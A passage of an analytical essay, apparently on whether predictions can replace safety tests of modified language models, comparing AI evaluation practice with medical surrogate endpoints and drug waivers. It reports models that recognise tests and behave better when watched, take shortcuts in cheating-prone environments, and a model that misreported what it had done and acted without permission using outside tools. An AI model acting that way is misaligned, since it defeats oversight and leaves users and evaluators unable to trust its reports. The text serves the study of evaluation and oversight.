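Users also keep talking to the old model while the test runs. If its flattery does $5,000 of harm a day and the test takes ten days, the delay adds $50,000 to c. The limit for a $10 million failure then rises from 0.22% to 0.78%, which is still far below 9.7%. For a $500,000 failure, it rises from 4.4% to 15.6%, which is above 9.7%, so the team should skip the test.

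The third argument is that the test itself may be misleading. A model that can tell it is being tested, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, may behave differently than it would with real users. A forecast from the vector and the original model's activations doesn't involve testing the changed model, so that model can't react to a test.

### Models that recognize tests

Recent models are good at telling tests from real use. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models transcripts of both and asked which was which. The models' AUROC ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. When Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify its own transcripts, it labeled 98.9 to 100% of those from standard tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. It apparently relied mostly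 on obvious cues, such as exam-style questions.

These experiments show what models can do when asked, but models may not consider the question during a test or act on the answer. The evidence on behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which steering models' awareness of being tested changed their safety-relevant behavior, though the size and direction of the change varied by model. It cites another in which adding statements such as "this is a test" to the written reasoning of open-weight models, or removing them, had at most a small effect on the models' answers.

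A newer model may be more sensitive to being told that it is in a benchmark. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) tested two Claude models in an environment that tempts them to cheat, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behavior. The line reduced the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 took a shortcut from 34% to 7%, but reduced Fable 5.1's share only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

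We can use these numbers to see how awareness would lower s. Suppose the model cheats in 34% of real tasks but only 7% of test runs. If the team runs the test ten times and counts any shortcut as a failure, the chance of catching the problem would be 52% (1 − 0.93¹⁰) instead of 98% (1 − 0.66¹⁰).

Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six models handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. All six did worse in the safety tests than in comparable real situations. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference to its score, but telling it the test's purpose raised the score substantially, and telling it a wrong purpose lowered the score. In the rule, a model that misunderstands a test raises the false-alarm rate f,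 and one that behaves well only because it recognizes the test lowers s.

A team can't easily find out which of these is happening. According to *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 reports signs that evaluation awareness affected the model's choices in 43% of audit transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema argues that the card gives little or no estimate of how much the behavior changed, or in which direction. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model so often stated that it was being tested.

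A model's failure to mention that it is being tested is also weak evidence that it hasn't noticed. In six open-weight models, Heidari and colleagues could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones by the models' activations, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it was aware of being tested. The two measures, activations and answers, hardly agreed on which prompts made a model suspicious.

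Researchers have tried to correct for a model's awareness of being tested by suppressing it inside the model, but this can also distort the test. In *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) held 5,000 neurons at their usual values, which reduced the share of responses that mentioned being tested from between 12.6 and 51.8% to at most 1.4%. In QwQ 32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even in responses that would not have mentioned a test. Only 4 to 10% of the drop was due to the missing statements about testing. Preserving the part of the neurons' output that promotes refusal eliminated about half of the drop. A developer who saw fewer refusals after such a correction could mistake damage from the correction for the model's true behavior.

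A more promising remedy is to make the test look like real use. Williams and colleagues took real conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after a user's message, and had the new model write the next response. GPT-5.2 classified 5.1% of these as tests, almost the same percentage as for real conversations. Across several releases, the frequency of some kind of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. This method predicted the direction of change in 12 of them, compared with 7 for a standard set of difficult prompts.

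Realistic conversations still don't guarantee a high s, because the sample may miss a rare failure. If a failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of 1 million has about a 10% chance of containing it. Checking that a test is realistic also requires data from deployment, as *The safe to dangerous shift is a fundamental problem* points out, so the team can't fully establish s before release.

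### A poor test does not improve the forecast

A test that catches fewer failures is worth less, so the limit c/(sL) rises as s falls, while q stays the same. With a $10 million loss and q = 9.7%, skipping the test is cheaper than running it only if the test catches fewer than about 2% of failures.

Even then, the team should not deploy the vector. In the example with a benefit of $200,000, suppose s falls from 0.9 to 0.1. The expected loss is about $968,000 if the team deploys the vector untested, $900,000 if it tests first, and $181,000 if it drops the vector. Dropping the vector is better than testing once s is below about 0.84. When failures are this costly, evidence that tests are unreliable is a reason to improve the tests or drop the intervention, but it doesn't make a forecast of success any safer to act on.

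Poor tests also make forecasts look better than they are. Researchers usually measure q by checking a forecaster against direct tests. If those tests catch only half of the failures that the forecaster missed, a measured rate of 9.7% means a true rate of about 19%. A forecaster fitted to such tests may learn to predict how a model behaves when it recognizes a test. Forecasts based on activations therefore don't avoid the problem of evaluation awareness, even though the team runs no test when making them.

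### Losses that are rare, extreme or irreversible

The rule is sensitive to rare disasters because it uses the average loss. Suppose 99% of failures cost $100,000 and 1% cost $100 million. The average loss is then about $1.1 million, which gives a limit of 2%, whereas using the typical loss of $100,000 would give 22%. A team that estimated L from its own past failures could easily have seen no $100 million failures, and would then skip tests it should run.

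If the loss has no upper bound, the limit is zero, so no forecast with any chance of error could justify skipping a test. But a test that misses any failures would also leave an unbounded expected loss, so the rule would forbid deployment with or without a test. Because the rule no longer helps the team choose, the team has to decide what probability of disaster it would accept and whether it can show that the risk is lower.

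Averaging is also a poor guide when the team can't recover from a single failure, because later successes can't make up for it. Making failures reversible partly solves this. A team that steers a model on its own servers can try the vector on a few users and switch it off if false reports increase, which lowers L and allows a less accurate forecast. A team that publishes the weights of a fine-tuned model doesn't have this option, because it can't take the weights back.

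## Where a prediction is already accepted in place of a test

### The chemical tests that Anthropic left out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 in May 2026 without having chemical weapons experts red-team it, meaning that no such experts tried to get dangerous help from the model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model confirms this. The company also ran no expert red teaming for biological weapons and no uplift trials, which measure how much better people do at a task with the model's help. It used only automated tests, and its argument about chemical risk has four steps:

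1. Experts had already red-teamed a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. They found that it could save an attacker time by pulling together published research, but that its reasoning contained errors that would make the attempt fail.
2. Anthropic gave both models the same automated tests in biology and organic chemistry.
3. Opus 4.8 was not more capable overall.
4. The experts' findings about Mythos Preview therefore set an upper limit on the chemical risk from Opus 4.8.

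This is a forecast about an untested behavior, based on other behaviors and another model. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial summary of the Mythos Preview card, only two experts did the chemical red teaming that the argument relies on.

The table shows some of the automated biology results. Higher scores mean more capability.

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| First long virology task, start to finish | 0.77 | 0.81 |
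| Second long virology task, start to finish | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Virology questions with images | 0.47 | 0.57 |
| Pathogens (of 10) whose DNA got past order screening | 7 | 0 |
| RNA design, best sequence | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| RNA prediction, all sequences | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| RNA prediction, top 5% of sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |

Opus 4.8 did better in two rows, and Anthropic gives a reason to discount each. It believes that the grading script for DNA screening wrongly penalized a reasonable approach by Mythos Preview. For RNA prediction, it argues that only the ranking of the best sequences matters in practice, because those are the ones a laboratory would make. Both explanations are plausible, but Anthropic added the top-5% measure in response to the RNA result, so that measure is weaker evidence than one chosen beforehand.

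Opus 4.8 also beat Mythos Preview on one of nine general life-science tasks, tied on one and did worse on seven. If chemical weapons work were a tenth task of the same kind, one win in nine would be consistent with up to a 43% chance that Opus 4.8 is better at it (a one-sided 95% bound). Being weaker overall therefore only loosely limits how good a model is at any single task, though a small lead in chemical weapons work would not make Opus 4.8 dangerous.

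The argument also covers only capabilities. A weaker model can be more willing to help an attacker, or easier to trick, than a stronger one. At the time of the release, anyone could use Opus 4.8, while only a few organizations could use Mythos Preview. Anthropic therefore also relies on safeguards, including classifiers that block the most serious requests and monitoring for chemical risks.

Anthropic did not carry over its earlier results on propensities (a model's tendencies to behave in certain ways) to Opus 4.8, but ran new tests of harmful requests and a new alignment assessment before release. It had good reason to retest, since it had removed the business training that made Opus 4.7 less honest. Most results improved, but Opus 4.8 resisted prompt injection (instructions hidden in the material an agent reads) somewhat less well than Opus 4.7 until Anthropic applied its safeguards.

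Anthropic had recently rewritten its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. The old threshold was significant help to attackers, while the new one is the ability to substitute for scarce world-leading specialists. A critic in *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* also objects that a model below the new threshold could still be above the old one. That is right in general, but Anthropic had judged Mythos Preview to be below the old threshold, so if Opus 4.8 really is no more capable than Mythos Preview, it is below both. The objection is stronger against future models, which Anthropic will compare only with the new, higher threshold.

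### When the rules let earlier results stand

The safety chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) has explicit rules for comparing a model with an earlier one. Providers of the most advanced models can follow this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The AI Office, which oversees these providers, has had enforcement powers since August 2026 (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

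A provider first needs a safe reference model. This is a model that has passed a full risk assessment, or one that was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025. The provider must know the model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. It may then treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" for a particular risk if:

- it foresees no materially different way in which the new model could cause harm,
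- the new model scores no higher on relevant lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless increases, and
- it knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities, safeguards or other characteristics that could materially raise the risk.

The benefits are limited, because the Code does not exempt the provider from running its own evaluations. The provider need not have independent evaluators test the model before release or give them free access afterwards. It also need not publish a summary of its report on the model, and if the model qualifies for every identified risk, the provider can skip the six-monthly updates of that report. If the reference model loses its status, the provider has six months to find another or do everything it skipped.

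The third condition is the weakest, because a provider can satisfy the part about *known* differences in propensities by not looking hard for them. The benchmarks in the second condition could reveal such differences, but only if the provider counts propensities such as honesty as relevant to the risk.

Another rule matters more for a team that steers or fine-tunes a released model. If the change undermines the provider's case that the risks are acceptable, the provider must complete a full assessment before releasing the changed version, but it need not repeat parts of earlier assessments that are "still appropriate". A forecast of side effects would have to establish whether an old test result is still appropriate after a new intervention, and the Code sets no accuracy standard for that judgment.

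Developers' frameworks mostly tie new assessments to capability. When Anthropic released Opus 4.8, its policy required a published risk analysis only if a model was "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks the company had already analyzed publicly, and Opus 4.8 was not. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, keeps the system of regular risk reports. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers new or updated deployments that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. A small update therefore falls outside the framework unless the model is unexpectedly capable.

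Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025 calls for a risk assessment when a new frontier model is first released, and another for later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. Under the 2024 version, the company aimed instead to repeat its evaluations at fixed intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and every three months of fine-tuning progress.

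A capability trigger makes sense for weapons, because a model that can't help with them is safe even if it is willing to help. It works poorly for deception, because a model can become less honest without becoming more capable.

### A model that failed its alignment tests

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September because of its own safety tests. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to the Wall Street Journal report *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026), the model was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become worse in two ways: it was not always honest with users about what it had and hadn't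 done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe.

The first problem resembles the false reports of finished work that the flattery team worries about. The new model was less honest than the previous one, although it would have been natural to predict from the minor version number that it would be at least as honest. OpenAI found this out because it tested honesty directly. It had already required alignment tests even for internal use of GPT-6 Astra and similar models, according to its *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*.

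The cancelled release shows that such tests can catch failures even though models can recognize when they are being tested. OpenAI gave up a more capable product because of the result, so it presumably considered the evidence strong. But we can't tell from one case how often such tests change a decision, and we only hear about the cases where they do.

### Surrogate endpoints in medicine

Drug regulators have accepted predictions in place of direct measurements for decades. A trial that tests whether a heart drug prevents deaths needs many patients and several years, so a company may instead measure a surrogate endpoint, something that changes sooner, such as blood pressure.

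A surrogate can predict very well which patients will die and still fail to predict how a drug will affect deaths. For example, a blood marker might be higher in patients who later die, and three drugs might lower it by 2, 4 and 6 points. In trials, the first drug might prevent 3 deaths per 100 patients, the second might cause 1 extra death and the third might prevent 1. The correlation between how much each drug lowered the marker and how many deaths it prevented would be −0.5, so drugs that lowered the marker more tended to prevent fewer deaths. This can happen if the marker is only a sign of the disease, or if a drug also affects survival in some other way.

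The best-known example is a pair of drugs against irregular heartbeats, encainide and flecainide. People with many extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die, and both drugs suppress these beats, which served as the surrogate. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved the drugs on that evidence, and doctors gave them to heart attack patients, believing they would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (Echt, Liebson and colleagues, 1991) then compared them with a placebo, only in patients whose extra beats the drugs had already suppressed. After ten months on average, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died (8.3%), compared with 26 of 743 on placebo (3.5%).

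To validate a surrogate, researchers therefore compare whole trials. For each trial i, they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, αᵢ, and its effect on the outcome that matters, βᵢ. They then fit

βᵢ = a + bαᵢ + εᵢ

and calculate the correlation R between the α and β values. R measures how well a drug's effect on the surrogate predicts its effect on patients, which the correlation among patients can't show.

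The German institute IQWiG, which assesses the benefits of drugs for the public health system, set thresholds for this correlation in a 2011 report on cancer trials. It considers a surrogate valid if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for R is at least 0.85, and invalid if the upper end is at most 0.7. In all other cases the surrogate's validity is unclear, but a company can still argue that its drug's effect on the surrogate is so large that some effect on the real outcome is almost certain.

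This standard is demanding. By the usual approximation for correlations, an observed R of 0.95 meets this standard with about 15 trials, but an R of 0.90 needs about 85.

The forecasts for new behaviors fall far short of IQWiG's standard. Liu and colleagues' best representations had a correlation of about 0.45 with the effects of training. If we treat their 49 trained values as 49 trials, the upper end of the confidence interval is roughly 0.65, so the forecast would count as invalid under that standard, not merely unproven. Ong and colleagues' propagation forecast is no better, with a correlation of 0.39 or less.

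Their probes show the same gap between the two kinds of correlation, since they were much better at detecting a behavior in ordinary answers than at predicting how steering would change it.

### Waivers of human bioequivalence studies

Regulators accept laboratory data more readily for generic drugs. A company that copies an existing tablet normally gives both products to volunteers and shows that they produce nearly the same drug levels in the blood. It can skip this study if it meets the conditions in guideline M9 (2019) of the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), whose members include the American, European and Japanese regulators.

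The waiver covers tablets, capsules and similar products that release the drug immediately and act through the bloodstream. The copy must generally contain the same active substance as the original, in the same strength and dosage form. The highest single dose must dissolve completely in at most 250 ml of liquid at every acidity between pH 1.2 and 6.8, roughly the range from the stomach to the intestine. Further conditions depend on the drug's permeability, or how well it passes through the gut wall. Permeability counts as high if the body absorbs at least 85% of the dose.

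| | High permeability (class I) | Low permeability (class III) |
|---|---|---|
| Dissolution of both products at three acidity levels | 85% within 15 minutes, or within 30 minutes with similar curves | 85% within 15 minutes |
| Inactive ingredients | May differ, except those that could affect absorption | Essentially the same, in similar amounts |

"Similar curves" has an exact definition too. The company measures the percentage dissolved at several times and calculates

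f₂ = 50 × log₁₀(100 / √(1 + D))

where D is the average squared difference between the two products. The value must be at least 50. A constant difference of 10 percentage points gives D = 100 and f₂ = 49.9, so it just fails.

These conditions exist because the drug in a swallowed tablet has to dissolve and then cross the gut wall. Both products contain the same drug, so it crosses in the same way unless another ingredient interferes. If it also dissolves quickly from both, little else could make the blood levels differ. The rules are stricter for class III because slow absorption gives other ingredients more opportunity to interfere.

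M9 excludes drugs with a narrow therapeutic index, for which a small change in dose can cause harm or make the treatment fail. The company must do the human study for these drugs even if the laboratory data are perfect. This agrees with the rule for skipping tests, since a wrong prediction about these drugs would do more harm.

Anthropic's argument about Opus 4.8 resembles such a waiver because it uses easier tests to compare a new product with one already tested. But when two tablets have the same active substance, that substance determines the result. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are different models, and nobody has shown which automated scores determine how much a model would help a chemist.

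### What medicine has and AI lacks

Medical surrogates have a long record. *Blood pressure lowering for prevention of cardiovascular disease and death* (Ettehad, Emdin and colleagues, 2016) pooled 123 trials with about 614,000 participants and found that lowering systolic pressure by 10 mmHg reduced major cardiovascular events by about a fifth. A regulator who accepts blood pressure as a surrogate for cardiovascular events can therefore rely on 123 comparisons between prediction and outcome. No forecaster of AI interventions has a comparable record on safety behaviors.

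The mechanism behind a bioequivalence waiver is also simple enough to check one step at a time. Ong and colleagues attempt something similar for steering with their propagation map, but their forecast also depends on probes that nobody fully understands. And a plausible mechanism isn't enough to replace a test, as the heart drugs showed.

Human bodies also change slowly, so a relation between blood pressure and strokes that held in 1990 still holds. Because language models change every few months, a forecaster validated on one version may need to be validated again on the next.

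Monitoring after approval lets regulators correct mistakes. Under its accelerated approval program, the FDA approves drugs based on surrogate endpoints that are only reasonably likely to predict a benefit, but it can require further trials and withdraw a drug if those trials fail. The EU Code also requires monitoring after release, and OpenAI compared its predictions for GPT-5.4 with the rates in real conversations. But no rule requires a developer that skipped a test because of a forecast to check later whether the forecast was right.

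In other ways, AI interventions are much easier to test than drugs. A developer can give the same prompt to the original and the changed model as often as it likes, whereas nobody can observe the same patient both taking and not taking a drug. A failed test injures no one if the model can't act outside the test environment. Testing can also take days rather than the years a drug company would need.

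Trial-level validation should therefore be quicker for AI than it was for drugs. Ong and colleagues tested roughly 50 steering vectors in each model, which is as many interventions as some medical fields test in decades. If the observed correlation were 0.95, far fewer would be enough to pass IQWiG's threshold. Developers could collect enough trials to validate a forecaster that good, but they don't have one. They also have to make sure their tests measure what happens in real use. M9 avoids this problem because a tablet dissolves the same way whether or not anyone is testing it.
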